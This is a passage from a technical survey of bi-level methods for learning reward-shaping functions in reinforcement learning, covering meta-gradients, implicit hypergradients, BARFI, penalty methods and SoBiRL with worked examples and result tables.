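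All of these tasks provide some true reward early in training, without which the outer loop has no signal. Chu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Multi-Objective Intrinsic Reward Learning for Conversational Recommender Systems*, addressed this problem for programs that question users about their tastes and then recommend an item. The only true reward is whether the conversation succeeds. Once a user has accepted an item, the method adds a potential-based term to the outer score for each step that changed the item's rank. The outer score also favours policies that make successful conversations more likely than failed ones. Using the same one-update meta-gradient, the method raised the success rate and shortened the conversations on three benchmarks.

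### Three approximations in BiPaRS

LIRPG learns a whole shaping reward from scratch, whereas BiPaRS learns only the weights w(s, a; φ) on a given heuristic f(s, a). Hu and colleagues start from a theorem about the outer gradient:

∇J = E[ ∇log π(a | s; θ) · Q(s, a) ]

This looks like the ordinary policy gradient, except that ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to φ. Q is the expected return on the true reward. The theorem assumes that the policy varies smoothly with φ. It does not specify how to compute ∇log π, which Hu and colleagues propose approximating in three ways.

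**Explicit mapping** makes the shaping weight an input of the policy network, alongside the state. By the chain rule, the gradient of log π with respect to φ is then the derivative of log π with respect to the weight, times the derivative of the weight with respect to φ. This takes little compute, but it measures how the current network's output changes with its input, and training on a different reward might change the policy in another way. For any given φ, each state always comes with the same weight, so training includes few examples of that state with other weights.

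**Meta-gradient learning** differentiates through the latest policy update, as LIRPG does. If the policy has n parameters and the shaping has m, the matrix D has n × m entries, or 10 million for n = 10,000 and m = 1,000. Hu and colleagues change the order of multiplication to avoid building D. For each sample, they first take the dot product of the true policy gradient and ∇log π, then multiply the shaping derivatives by the resulting number. This reduces the work per sample to about n + m operations, or 11,000 here.

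**Incremental meta-gradient learning** also counts the effect of φ on earlier updates. It stores a matrix M, the derivative of the current policy parameters with respect to φ, and revises it at each update:

M ← (I + αH)M + D

I is the identity matrix, and H contains the second derivatives of the shaped return, estimated from the samples. The term αHM passes on the effects of earlier shaping, while D adds the effect on the latest update. This avoids the short horizon at a high price:

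| Approximation | Effect of φ that it counts | Cost with N samples |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit mapping | Response of the network to its input | m |
| Meta-gradient | Latest policy update | N(n + m) |
| Incremental meta-gradient | All updates so far | Nn³ |

For Humanoid, the robot with the largest state, the incremental version was too computationally demanding. Hu and colleagues shrank its policy network to two layers of 32 units and dropped the term containing H. Without that term, M is the sum of the effects on the individual updates.

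### Tests with good and bad heuristics

The first tests used cartpole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. The true reward is −1 when the episode ends with a fall and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. All versions trained the policy with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, for 1.2 million steps, and every shaping weight started at 1. Hu and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

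A helpful heuristic, a bonus of 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole leans, brought modest gains. When the agent could choose only between two fixed pushes, PPO alone kept the pole up for about 170 steps, and all the shaping methods came close to 200. Adding the bonus directly worked about as well as learning its weight. When the agent could choose the strength of its push, even PPO alone did nearly as well as the shaping methods. In that setting, the average weight rose to 1.5 with the meta-gradient method and 1.8 with its incremental version.

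In the next test, the agent lost 0.1 whenever it reduced the lean of the pole. Directly adding this penalty gave poor results throughout training. With variable force, the two meta-gradient versions reached about 180 steps, close to PPO without shaping, and explicit mapping reached 130. The learned weights became negative, which turned the penalty into a bonus. New agents trained with these weights from the start learned faster and performed better at the end than agents without shaping.

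Random shaping rewards between −1 and 1 were harder to handle. With variable force, explicit mapping did best, at about 170 steps. With two fixed pushes, all three approximations reached about 150 steps, which beat the other shaping methods but fell short of the 170 that PPO reached without shaping. The outer loop reduced the harm from these useless rewards but did not eliminate it.

These results also depend on the outer learning rate, which Hu and colleagues set 50 times higher for the harmful and random heuristics than for the helpful one, so that the weights would move quickly away from 1. A designer couldn't make that choice so easily in practice, because it requires knowing beforehand that the heuristic is poor.

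The third group of tests used five MuJoCo robots and a heuristic that rewards small joint torques:

f(s, a) = c (0.25 − average absolute torque)

Here c is a constant that puts f on the scale of the true reward. Low torque conflicts with fast movement, so this heuristic is likely to worsen the policy. Over ten seeds on Hopper, the two meta-gradient versions did far better than the methods that used the heuristic as given, and explicit mapping did slightly worse than the meta-gradient versions. The Hopper agents first reduced their torque and later raised it. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the learned weights only slowed the fall in torque. The experiment shows that an outer loop can limit the harm from a bad heuristic, but not that learned weights improve on a good one in tasks of this difficulty.

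### A single weight is sometimes enough

A reviewer of the paper by Hu and colleagues noticed that varying the weight by state had no obvious use in these tests. Apart from the random one, each heuristic was either good in every state or bad in every state, so a single weight might have done as well. The reviewer asked for a comparison with a single weight and for a test in which the heuristic helps in only half of the states.

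In a reply published by NeurIPS, Hu and colleagues reported both. When the heuristic was uniformly helpful or uniformly harmful, learning was faster and results were better with a single weight than with any of the three state-wise versions. They then rewarded the correct push when the pole leaned to one side and penalised it when the pole leaned to the other. Here the state-wise weights did best, and a plot of 100 states showed that they varied considerably with the cart's position and the pole's angle. These results support starting with one weight and adding more only if the heuristic's value is likely to vary between states.

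Other objections remained. One reviewer pointed out that the torque heuristic came from research on safety, where it served as a constraint, so an outer loop that overrides it to earn more true reward may defeat its purpose. The same reviewer saw no clear reason to prefer any one of the three approximations. Another reviewer objected that potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, whereas BiPaRS relies on the outer loop learning well enough. Hu and colleagues replied that with neural networks, learning a good policy matters more than preserving the optimum in theory. The reviewer called this debatable and maintained a negative verdict, repeating that others had proved one of the comparison methods, DPBA, to be faulty and adding that Hu and colleagues had ignored this in their reply. The conference accepted the paper, expecting Hu and colleagues to add the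 new experiments.

### What one update leaves out

A one-step meta-gradient for the shaping reward is based on the true return immediately after the next policy update. Suppose a bonus leads an agent towards a key that opens a door to a large reward. At first, the agent spends more time fetching the key and collects fewer of the small rewards nearby. Its true return falls, so the one-step gradient lowers the bonus, even though the return would have risen many updates later, once the agent had learned to use the key. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (2019) calls a meta-gradient through one update myopic for this reason.

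Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named this problem short-horizon bias in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, which studied automatic choice of the learning rate. A lower learning rate quickly reduces the error from noisy updates, but it also slows progress in directions where the loss changes gently. Most of the harm from slower progress appears after a short horizon has ended, so the chosen learning rates are too low. In experiments with neural networks, they were too low by several orders of magnitude even with a horizon of 100 updates. In the paper's simplified model, the bias disappeared if the updates had no noise or if the loss was equally steep in all directions.

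These results may not apply to rewards. *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (2021) notes that the bias has been observed mainly with settings such as the learning rate, and that several studies of other learned quantities found no significant bias. The scale of a shaping reward is still likely to show the bias, because it can act like a step size.

The two-action example shows how much the horizon can matter. The following table gives the derivative of the true return after K policy updates, with z = 1 throughout:

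| Updates K | Starting from p = 0.5 | Starting from p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.123 | −0.0002 |
| 5 | −0.360 | −0.0009 |
| 10 | −0.275 | −0.0016 |
| 100 | −0.02 | −0.0050 |

Starting from p = 0.5, differentiating through five updates gives a gradient three times as large as differentiating through one. With more than five, the gradient shrinks again, because the agent ends up choosing B almost every time whether z is 1 or slightly less. Starting from p = 0.01, differentiating through 100 updates gives a gradient only 4% as large as the one-update gradient at p = 0.5. Differentiating through more updates corrects the short horizon, but it doesn't help once the policy is almost deterministic.

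### The price of more updates

The usual way to differentiate through K updates, called unrolling, is to record them all and work backwards from the final score. *PERK* (2025), a study of language models that learn while answering, explains that the memory needed grows in proportion to K. A policy with a million parameters takes up 4 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so storing a copy after each of 10,000 updates takes 40 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results.

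Two other papers from 2025 reduce the memory needed to compute the outer gradient. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* works backwards one update at a time, so the program never holds the operations of the whole training run in memory at once. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* changes the order in which the software computes second derivatives, which saves both memory and time without changing the result. Neither method makes the gradient less noisy, which is often the greater problem in reinforcement learning.

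Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *One Step at a Time*, measured this noise on the video game Snake. Their outer loop adjusted four settings of A2C, including the discount factor, rather than a reward. The results come from only three runs each:

| Updates in the meta-gradient | Final return | Relative noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
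| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| Mixture of 1 to 3 | 115 | 1.7 |
| Mixture of 1 to 5 | 113 | 2.6 |

Three updates worked better than one, but with ten the noise cancelled almost all of the gain. In a simpler problem, Bonnet and colleagues removed most of the noise by averaging 256 meta-gradients at every step, and longer horizons then led to faster learning and better results. For Snake they used a method that needs less computation, a weighted average of the gradients over different horizons that gives the shorter ones more weight. This average matched the best return with less than half the noise.

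When there is more than one policy update, a change in φ alters the policy produced by the first update, which alters the data the agent collects for the next. An exact derivative needs an extra term, the sampling correction, to account for this. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) found that most methods, including LIRPG, leave it out. The term is zero for a single update from a fixed policy, so the omission matters only when differentiating through more than one update.

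Including the correction makes the gradient estimate noisier. In a small learning problem with 79 updates, the exact estimator's variance was several orders of magnitude higher than the one-step estimator's. Using more data in each policy update made the correction noisier, because it depends on the probability of every recorded action. In a grid world, the number of updates included in the gradient affected the results most. The correction helped over short horizons but made learning very slow over long ones. Vuorio and colleagues conclude that all the estimators they tried have severe drawbacks, although they tested them on only a few simple problems.

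*Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021) extends the horizon to include later learning without differentiating through it. The agent trains for some extra updates, and the resulting policy becomes a fixed target. The outer loop then differentiates through only a shorter run of updates, adjusting its parameters so that this run ends closer to the target.

### Bias from sampling and from cutting the chain

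Recent work has described the errors in these estimates more precisely. One source of error is the data used for the inner update. In the two-action example, suppose the agent updates from a single sampled action and the outer loop evaluates the resulting policy exactly. If the agent samples A, z has no effect and the meta-gradient is zero. If it samples B, θ moves to −1 and the meta-gradient is −0.197. The average meta-gradient is −0.098, compared with −0.123 for an exact update.

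*Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) bounds this difference for methods that learn a good starting policy. With m episodes per inner update, the paper's bound on the bias is proportional to 1/m, while an earlier style of argument gives 1/√m. Using 100 times as many episodes therefore lowers the bound by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

Whether the difference counts as an error depends on how the agent trains. If it updates from single samples, −0.098 is the correct derivative of its expected true return. Vuorio and colleagues criticise earlier methods that estimate the second derivatives of the expected return. They argue that real agents update from samples, so the derivative should pass through the sampled update. In their experiments, one of the earlier methods moved the outer parameters away from a good solution.

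Another error comes from cutting the chain of updates short. Each update multiplies the effect of earlier shaping by I + αH, the same factor as in the incremental version of BiPaRS. *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026) compares ways to approximate a product of such factors, again for methods that learn a starting point. Suppose there are ten updates and αH has size at most 0.1. Ignoring the factors gives an error of up to 159% of the final gradient's length. Keeping only the last three factors lowers this limit to 126%. Expanding the product and keeping all terms up to third order in αH lowers it to about 2%. These are worst-case limits, so the actual errors may be much smaller.

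Truncating the gradient to the last few policy updates does little harm when the effect of earlier changes fades quickly. *DRILL* (2026), which trains an agent's model of the world through its effect on the policy, measured how fast this effect fades in two problems small enough to compute the exact gradient. Each inner update shrank the effect of an earlier change to about 0.64 of its size in a grid world, and to about 0.73 in a reduced version of MT10, a set of ten robot tasks. If every update contributes equally at first, a gradient through the last five misses about 11% of the total effect in the grid world and 21% in the robot tasks.

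The two-action example behaves quite differently at p = 0.01. Each update preserves about 99% of an earlier change in θ, so the last five updates account for only a small part of the total effect. The shaped return has no optimum at any finite θ, and nothing pulls the policy back towards a particular value. Entropy regularisation adds such a pull. It also allows implicit differentiation, which differentiates the inner optimum directly instead of going through the chain of updates.

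## Computing the outer gradient at the inner optimum

Implicit differentiation computes the hypergradient from the inner optimum, without a record of the updates that led there, so its memory use doesn't grow with their number. But the inner loop has to get close to an optimum, and that optimum has to vary smoothly with φ.

### From a zero gradient to a derivative

Let g(θ, φ) be the gradient, with respect to θ, of the inner objective, which is the shaped return plus any regularisation. At an inner optimum θ*(φ), no small change in θ improves this objective, so

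g(θ*(φ), φ) = 0

This holds for every φ. When φ changes slightly, θ* has to change by just enough to keep g at zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to φ gives

H · dθ*/dφ + C = 0

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the inner objective with respect to θ. C is the derivative of g with respect to φ while θ stays fixed. Solving for dθ*/dφ and applying the chain rule gives the implicit hypergradient:

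∇J(θ*(φ)) with respect to φ = −Cᵀ H⁻¹ ∇J(θ*) with respect to θ

The last factor is the ordinary policy gradient on the true reward, evaluated at the trained policy. C measures how much the inner policy gradient changes with each shaping parameter. It equals D, the matrix from the one-update method, divided by the step size α.

The inverse Hessian converts the change in the inner gradient caused by φ into a change in the policy parameters. After φ changes, the parameters move until the inner gradient is zero again. They move a short way in directions where the inner objective curves steeply and much further where it is nearly flat. A one-update meta-gradient ignores these differences in curvature.

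Take the two-action example at z = 1, where A has a shaped reward of 1 and B has a shaped reward of 2z = 2. Add an entropy bonus with weight τ = 0.5. The calculation is then:

- The optimal logit is θ* = (1 − 2z)/τ = −2, so the agent picks A with probability p = 0.119.
- The second derivative is H = −τp(1 − p) = −0.0525.
- The push is C = −2p(1 − p) = −0.21.
- The optimal logit therefore changes by −C/H = −4 per unit of z.
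- The derivative of the true return with respect to the logit is p(1 − p) = 0.105.
- The hypergradient is the product, −4 × 0.105 = −0.42.

This result doesn't depend on where training started, but the one-update gradient shrank by a factor of 630 when the agent began at p = 0.01 instead of p = 0.5.

The formula is exact only at the optimum. If the inner loop stopped early at p = 0.3, the same calculation would give −0.57, which has the right sign but the wrong size.

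Independence from the starting point also has a drawback. A shaping reward that makes the agent learn faster but leaves the final policy the same has an implicit hypergradient of zero. A method based on the inner optimum therefore needs another way to favour faster learning.

### Smoothness against accuracy

Without regularisation, the true return in the two-action example drops from 1 to 0 at z = 0.5 and has zero slope elsewhere. An entropy bonus smooths this step, and τ determines how steep the slope is:

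| Weight z | True return, no entropy bonus | True return, τ = 0.5 | Slope, τ = 0.5 | True return, τ = 0.1 | Slope, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.42 | 0.00005 | −0.0009 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.96 | 0.12 | −2.1 |
| 0.5 | Undefined | 0.50 | −1.0 | 0.50 | −5.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 | −0.42 | 0.99995 | −0.0009 |

With τ = 0.5, the outer loop has a useful slope at every z in the table. With τ = 0.1, the slope is almost zero except near z = 0.5, so an outer loop that starts at z = 1 barely moves.

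The larger τ makes the policy less accurate. Even with no bonus (z = 0), the agent picks B 12% of the time. The outer loop can compensate by turning the bonus into a penalty, and z = −0.65 raises p to 0.99. If bounds on z rule that out, the agent loses some true return. A designer can also remove the randomness after training by having the agent always take its most likely action, but this isn't always enough in longer tasks, where the entropy bonus can favour a route on which many actions are acceptable over a better route that allows no mistakes.

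One remedy is to start with a large τ and lower it gradually. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* proves that, as τ falls to zero, the regularised optimum approaches the most random of the policies that are optimal without the bonus. In the tie at z = 0.5, for example, that policy is p = 0.5. In the paper's test on a grid of 100 squares, where the outer loop chooses the position of a goal, a decreasing τ led to better solutions than either of two fixed values, one large and one small. A later section covers how fast τ can fall.

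### Multiplying by the inverse without storing it

A policy with a million parameters has a Hessian H with a trillion entries, which would take 4 terabytes to store at four bytes per entry. But computing the hypergradient requires only the product of H⁻¹ and one vector, the true policy gradient.

Software for automatic differentiation can compute Hv for any vector v without building H. It takes the dot product of the inner gradient g and v, which is a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to θ. This costs only a few times as much as computing g. The Neumann series then builds the inverse from such products:

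−H⁻¹ = η [ I + (I + ηH) + (I + ηH)² + (I + ηH)³ + … ]

It is the matrix version of the geometric series 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + …, and η is a positive scaling constant. The program works as follows:

1. Set v to the true policy gradient, and start a running sum at v.
2. Replace v by v + ηHv and add the new v to the sum.
3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times, then multiply the sum by η.
4. Multiply the result by Cᵀ, again by differentiating a dot product, this time with respect to φ.

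The factor I + ηH also appeared in the chain of policy updates, with the step size α in place of η. Truncating the series after a few terms therefore has the same effect as differentiating through a few updates, all taken at the optimum.

The series converges if every eigenvalue of H lies between −2/η and 0. In the two-action example, H = −0.0525, so η must be below 38. Six terms give 28% of the inverse at η = 1 and 99% at η = 10. At η = 40, the terms alternate in sign and each is 10% larger in magnitude than the last, so adding terms makes the estimate worse.

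If H has a positive eigenvalue, the inner loop has stopped at a point that isn't a maximum, and the terms of the series grow however small η is. An eigenvalue of zero makes H impossible to invert, but does no harm if moving along its eigenvector leaves the policy unchanged. For example, adding the same number to every logit of a softmax policy changes no probabilities, so the true policy gradient has no component in that direction, and neither do the terms of the series. But if two different policies tie on the shaped return and differ in true return, the sum grows without limit.

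A penalty of (λ/2)|θ|² on the policy parameters lowers every eigenvalue by λ. A large enough λ makes them all negative, although it also pulls the policy towards θ = 0.

### BARFI's learned reward and discount

BARFI, published in 2023, applies implicit differentiation to reward shaping. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, train the agent on a mixture of three parts:

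F(s, a; φ) + u(s; φ) r(s, a) + w(s; φ) f(s, a)

The first part is a free learned reward, and the other two reweight the true reward r and the designer's heuristic f in each state.

BARFI also learns the discount factor γ′ that the agent uses in training. The outer loop maximises

J(θ*(φ, γ′)) − λγ′

Through this penalty, BARFI favours rewards that make learning easier. A low γ′ makes the agent short-sighted. In a corridor of 20 steps with a reward only at the end, γ′ = 0.5 shrinks that reward to about a millionth of its value at the start. The agent can still reach the end if it receives learned reward for good steps much earlier. At γ′ = 0, the learned reward alone has to rank the actions in every state. The penalty therefore favours rewards that give immediate feedback, while the true return J ensures that the feedback leads to the right behaviour.

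Gupta and colleagues add that a learned reward can correct flaws in the learning algorithm. Most policy-gradient programs leave out a factor of γᵗ that belongs in the update at step t, so they don't follow the exact gradient of any objective. With γ′ = 0 and a suitable learned reward, the flawed update equals the correct one. But the reward in the proof depends on the current policy's values and state visits, so the outer loop would have to keep changing it as the policy improves.

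### Warm-up and warm starts

BARFI trains the policy with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that uses the returns of whole episodes. It begins with a warm-up of 30 to 150 episodes, depending on the task, and trains an initial policy on them. During this phase the agent simply adds the heuristic to the true reward. Each later round then has four steps:

1. The agent collects three new episodes, which supply the true policy gradient.
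2. The program estimates H and C from stored older episodes and computes the hypergradient with five steps of the Neumann series.
3. The outer loop updates φ and γ′, and the new episodes join the store.
4. The inner loop makes 15 policy updates on stored episodes.

The policy updates start from the previous round's policy. This warm start works because regularisation makes the optimum move only a little when φ changes a little, so a few updates may be enough to reach the new optimum. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that 15 updates may not reach it, and point out that the resulting error is bounded if the policy ends close to it.

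The series is also a rough approximation at BARFI's settings, where η was 0.0005 in most experiments. For two directions with curvatures of −1 and −100, the true inverse gives the first 100 times the weight of the second, but the truncated series gives it only 1.13 times the weight. Unless the curvatures are in the hundreds or thousands, which large rewards can produce, the outer step points almost the same way as a one-update meta-gradient computed at the current policy. BARFI's results are therefore better evidence for its whole procedure than for the inverse Hessian.

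### BARFI with good and bad heuristics

The first tests used two classic control tasks. In CartPole, where the best possible return is 500, the aligned heuristic gave a bonus of 5 for each action that matched a well-tuned controller and a penalty of 1 for every other action. The misaligned heuristic was its exact negative. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the true reward is 1 at the top. One heuristic rewarded pushing in the direction of travel, which is a good strategy, and the other rewarded speed. The true returns were:

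| Training reward | CartPole, aligned | CartPole, misaligned | MountainCar, push with motion | MountainCar, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| True reward plus heuristic | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-style shaping | 8.98 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in all four columns. Plain addition did slightly better than BARFI with the aligned CartPole heuristic but very poorly with the misaligned one.

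Potential-style shaping did the opposite because it reversed the sign of each CartPole heuristic. Gupta and colleagues used the heuristic as the potential, so the shaping reward was γf(s′, a′) − f(s, a). Over an episode these terms cancel in pairs, so shaping contributes only −f(s, a) to the return that follows an action. The usual guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply because it requires a potential that depends only on the state.

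The misaligned heuristic is also unusually informative, because it is the exact negative of expert advice and a single negative weight can recover that advice. A heuristic with no useful information would test the method differently.

The comparison has no agent trained on the true reward alone, so the CartPole results don't show whether BARFI's heuristics helped or only did no harm. In MountainCar, the score of 0.00 in the speed column suggests that the true reward alone would also have failed. Speed depends only on the state, so it is a valid potential, and Gupta and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged.

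In a grid world, the agent received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal in the far corner and a bonus of 50 each time it entered the central square. Agents trained on the sum of the two learned to circle the centre. BARFI learned a negative weight for the bonus, and its agent reached the goal. In a second version, the heuristic reward drew the agent towards the goal in one part of the grid but encouraged it to stay near the start in another. BARFI learned to reverse the heuristic near the start.

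The largest test used the simulated robot HalfCheetah. The true reward was forward movement, and the heuristic penalised joint effort. All methods learned at the standard penalty. When Gupta and colleagues multiplied the penalty by four, over 15 runs, only BARFI and an unrolled version of it made progress. This test shows that the method works with a neural-network policy, but the shaping was simple, as the outer loop adjusted only a constant and one weight on the penalty, and the discount stayed fixed.

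Unrolled BARFI differentiates through every inner update, so its computing time and memory grew with the number of updates. The implicit version needs only the final policy and a few Hessian-vector products. Gupta and colleagues therefore don't recommend the unrolled version. The experiments together still took 15 to 16 years of processor time, and the results were sensitive to the step sizes of both loops.

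### When the policy generates the outer data

In most bi-level problems, the outer score uses fixed data. For example, an engineer tuning an image classifier can measure its error on the same validation images after every training run. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is impossible when the inner problem is reinforcement learning, because the outer loop scores episodes that the trained policy generates. Changing φ therefore also changes the data.

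Let U(φ) be the score of one episode. The gradient of its average has two terms:

∇E[U(φ)] = E[ U(φ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ*(φ)) ] + E[ ∇U(φ) ]

Every ∇ is with respect to φ. The first term accounts for the change in which episodes occur, and the second for the change in the score of a given episode. If the outer score is the true return, U doesn't depend on φ, so the first term is the whole hypergradient and an outer loop that omitted it would compute a gradient of zero.

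The omission is easier to miss in learning from human preferences, where people compare pairs of episodes and U measures how well the learned reward predicts their choices. The standard procedure alternates between training a policy and fitting the reward to the collected comparisons. The fitting step treats the comparisons as fixed, so it uses only the second term. Chakraborty and colleagues add the first term by implicit differentiation.

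They tested their algorithm on a walking task and two robot-arm tasks, opening a door and pressing a button, with a simulated teacher that sometimes made mistakes. The algorithm needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods and performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* found a similar effect in its grid task, where an outer loop that ignored the policy's response got stuck at a worse solution.

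The extra term doesn't always help. It favours any change in behaviour that makes the comparisons easier to predict, even if the new behaviour is no better by the teacher's standards.

The policy's influence on its own data also affects the Hessian. For an episode with return G and log-probability log P, the second derivative of the expected return is

E[ G (∇²log P + ∇log P ∇log Pᵀ) ]

where ∇ is now with respect to θ. The first part treats the data as fixed, and the second accounts for the change in the data. The expression for H in PARL contains only the first part. In the two-action example at τ = 0.5, this omission would change the hypergradient from −0.42 to −0.08. Adding 10 to the reward of both actions, which has no effect on the policy, would shrink it further to −0.02. Subtracting the average regularised return from G removes the error in this example. BARFI also uses only the first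 part, but there it matches the inner loop, which trains on stored episodes.

### Comparing two policies instead

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, object to implicit differentiation because a policy's return is not concave in its parameters, which they argue leaves the implicit gradient not well defined. This is too strong as a general rule, since the derivation needs only an isolated optimum with an invertible Hessian. Without regularisation, however, even this condition often fails.

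Their alternative is a penalty. The outer loop may choose any policy π, but pays for every bit of shaped return that π gives up:

maximise J(π) − (1/ε) [ J̃(π*, φ) − J̃(π, φ) ]

Here J̃ includes the entropy bonus, π* is the inner optimum for the current φ, and ε is a small positive number. As ε approaches zero, the penalty rules out every policy except π*, restoring the original problem.

For a fixed φ, the best π in this expression maximises J̃ + εJ. It is the policy an agent would learn if the designer added ε times the true reward to the shaped reward. Call it π_ε. Because both π* and π_ε are already optimal for their own objectives, a small change in either has no first-order effect, and only the direct effect of φ on the rewards remains. The derivation in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* then gives, in this notation,

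∇J ≈ (1/ε) [ E(Σₜ γᵗ∇F(sₜ, aₜ; φ) under π_ε) − E(Σₜ γᵗ∇F(sₜ, aₜ; φ) under π*) ]

where ∇ is with respect to φ. If F is a weighted sum of heuristics, ∇F consists of the heuristics themselves. The outer loop raises the weight of a heuristic when the agent with the extra true reward collects more of it than the other agent does. The formula contains no second derivatives, but the inner loop has to train two policies.

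The paper proves that the error of this gradient is proportional to ε. The two-action example at z = 1 and τ = 0.5 shows the price of a small ε. The last column gives the number of actions to sample from each policy for the difference between them to equal two standard errors:

| ε | Estimated hypergradient | Sampled actions per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.76 | 10 |
| 0.1 | −0.453 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 | −0.423 | 190,000 |
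| Exact | −0.420 | – |

Dividing ε by 10 removes about nine tenths of the error but requires about 100 times as much data. The method also divides any mistake in training the two policies by ε.

Shen and colleagues propose a second penalty based on the Bellman error, which measures how far the policy's choices in individual states fall short of the best ones. To keep the policy's shortfall below δ, the weight 1/ε must be proportional to 1/δ for the first penalty, but only to 1/√δ for the Bellman penalty. The two penalties measure the shortfall differently, so the weights aren't directly comparable.

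### The closed form for Boltzmann policies

Entropy regularisation also allows an exact hypergradient without a Hessian. In a task with finitely many states and actions, the regularised optimum is a Boltzmann policy:

π*(a | s) = exp[ (Q̃(s, a) − Ṽ(s)) / τ ]

Q̃(s, a) is the highest expected shaped return, including later entropy bonuses, after action a in state s. Ṽ(s) equals τ log Σ exp(Q̃(s, a)/τ), summed over the actions, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to φ gives

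∇log π*(a | s) = [ ∇Q̃(s, a) − ∇Ṽ(s) ] / τ

This is the quantity that Hu and colleagues' theorem about the outer gradient requires and that BiPaRS only approximates. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, show how to estimate it from samples:

∇Q̃(s, a) = E[ ∇F(s₀, a₀) + γ∇F(s₁, a₁) + γ²∇F(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The agent starts with action a in state s and then follows π*. For ∇Ṽ(s), it also chooses the first action by π*. The derivative of the value is itself a value function, with ∇F as the reward. Its discounted sum always converges because γ is below 1, whereas the Neumann series for the Hessian converges only for a suitable η.

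In the two-action example, ∇F with respect to z is 0 for A and 2 for B. So ∇Q̃ is 0 for A, and ∇Ṽ is 2 × 0.881 = 1.76. The derivative of log π* for A is therefore (0 − 1.76)/0.5 = −3.52. Only A earns a true reward, so the hypergradient is 0.119 × (−3.52) = −0.42, the same as before.

Estimating it from samples is difficult when τ is small. At τ = 0.1, an episode in which the agent picks A contributes −20 to the average, and every other episode contributes zero. The agent picks A only once in about 22,000 episodes, so a typical batch gives an estimate of zero.

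Yang and colleagues call their algorithm SoBiRL. It trains the policy close to its optimum, estimates the hypergradient from sampled episodes and then updates φ. The version with guarantees for sampled data needs a simulator that can restart from any state and action. Although reward shaping is one of their motivating examples, they tested SoBiRL on learning from preferences, with 3,000 pairs of episodes per run and five runs per task. Their comparison included the standard alternating procedure, Shen and colleagues' penalty method and an agent trained on the true reward with soft actor-critic:

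| Task | Alternating | Penalty | SoBiRL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,125 | 6,798 | 8,460 | 9,780 |
| Seaquest | 562 | 651 | 747 | 891 |
| Space Invaders | 484 | 554 | 596 | 784 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,467 | 4,023 | 4,284 | 5,770 |
| Walker2d | 2,389 | 2,258 | 2,996 | 4,553 |
| Hopper | 2,456 | 2,799 | 2,812 | 2,208 |

SoBiRL had the highest average of these three preference-based methods on every task, though its lead over the penalty method on Hopper was negligible. HPGD, which also uses no second derivatives, did slightly better than SoBiRL on Space Invaders. The agent trained on the true reward was clearly ahead of SoBiRL on most tasks, although Yang and colleagues describe the two as on a par.

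SoBiRL played BeamRider better than the alternating procedure, even though its reward predicted only about 54% of the preferences correctly, barely better than chance, compared with about 85% for the alternating procedure's reward. Yang and colleagues attribute the better play to the part of the hypergradient that accounts for the policy's response to φ, which they describe as exploring for rewards that lead to better policies. But the outer score in this experiment was the accuracy of those predictions, so the theory doesn't explain why a reward that scored poorly led to better play.

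The closed form assumes that the agent can represent the exact Boltzmann policy, which is possible with a table of probabilities but usually not with a neural network. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* extends the method to this second case using the same formula. It bounds the resulting error by two gaps between the trained policy and the Boltzmann policy, one in their log-probabilities and one in the derivatives of those log-probabilities. Both gaps vanish if the network is flexible enough. Unlike the penalty method, this approach has no ε that trades accuracy against noise.

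The algorithm trains critics to predict the discounted sums of ∇F, which takes the place of the reward. ∇F has one component per shaping parameter, so each critic has to predict that many values, which could be a burden if the reward network is large.

Although the algorithm never computes the Hessian, the paper's analysis also assumes that it is invertible at the selected inner optimum. Without this condition, a tiny change in φ could make the trained policy jump to a different optimum, in which case the hypergradient would not exist.

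## Searching over rewards without an outer gradient

Meta-gradients and implicit hypergradients both start from the true policy gradient, which the outer loop estimates from recorded states, actions and rewards. When those records aren't available, or the shaping reward has no differentiable parameters, the outer loop can search instead. It trains a policy on each of several shaping rewards, compares the policies' scores and uses them to choose which rewards to try next.

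### When search is the only option

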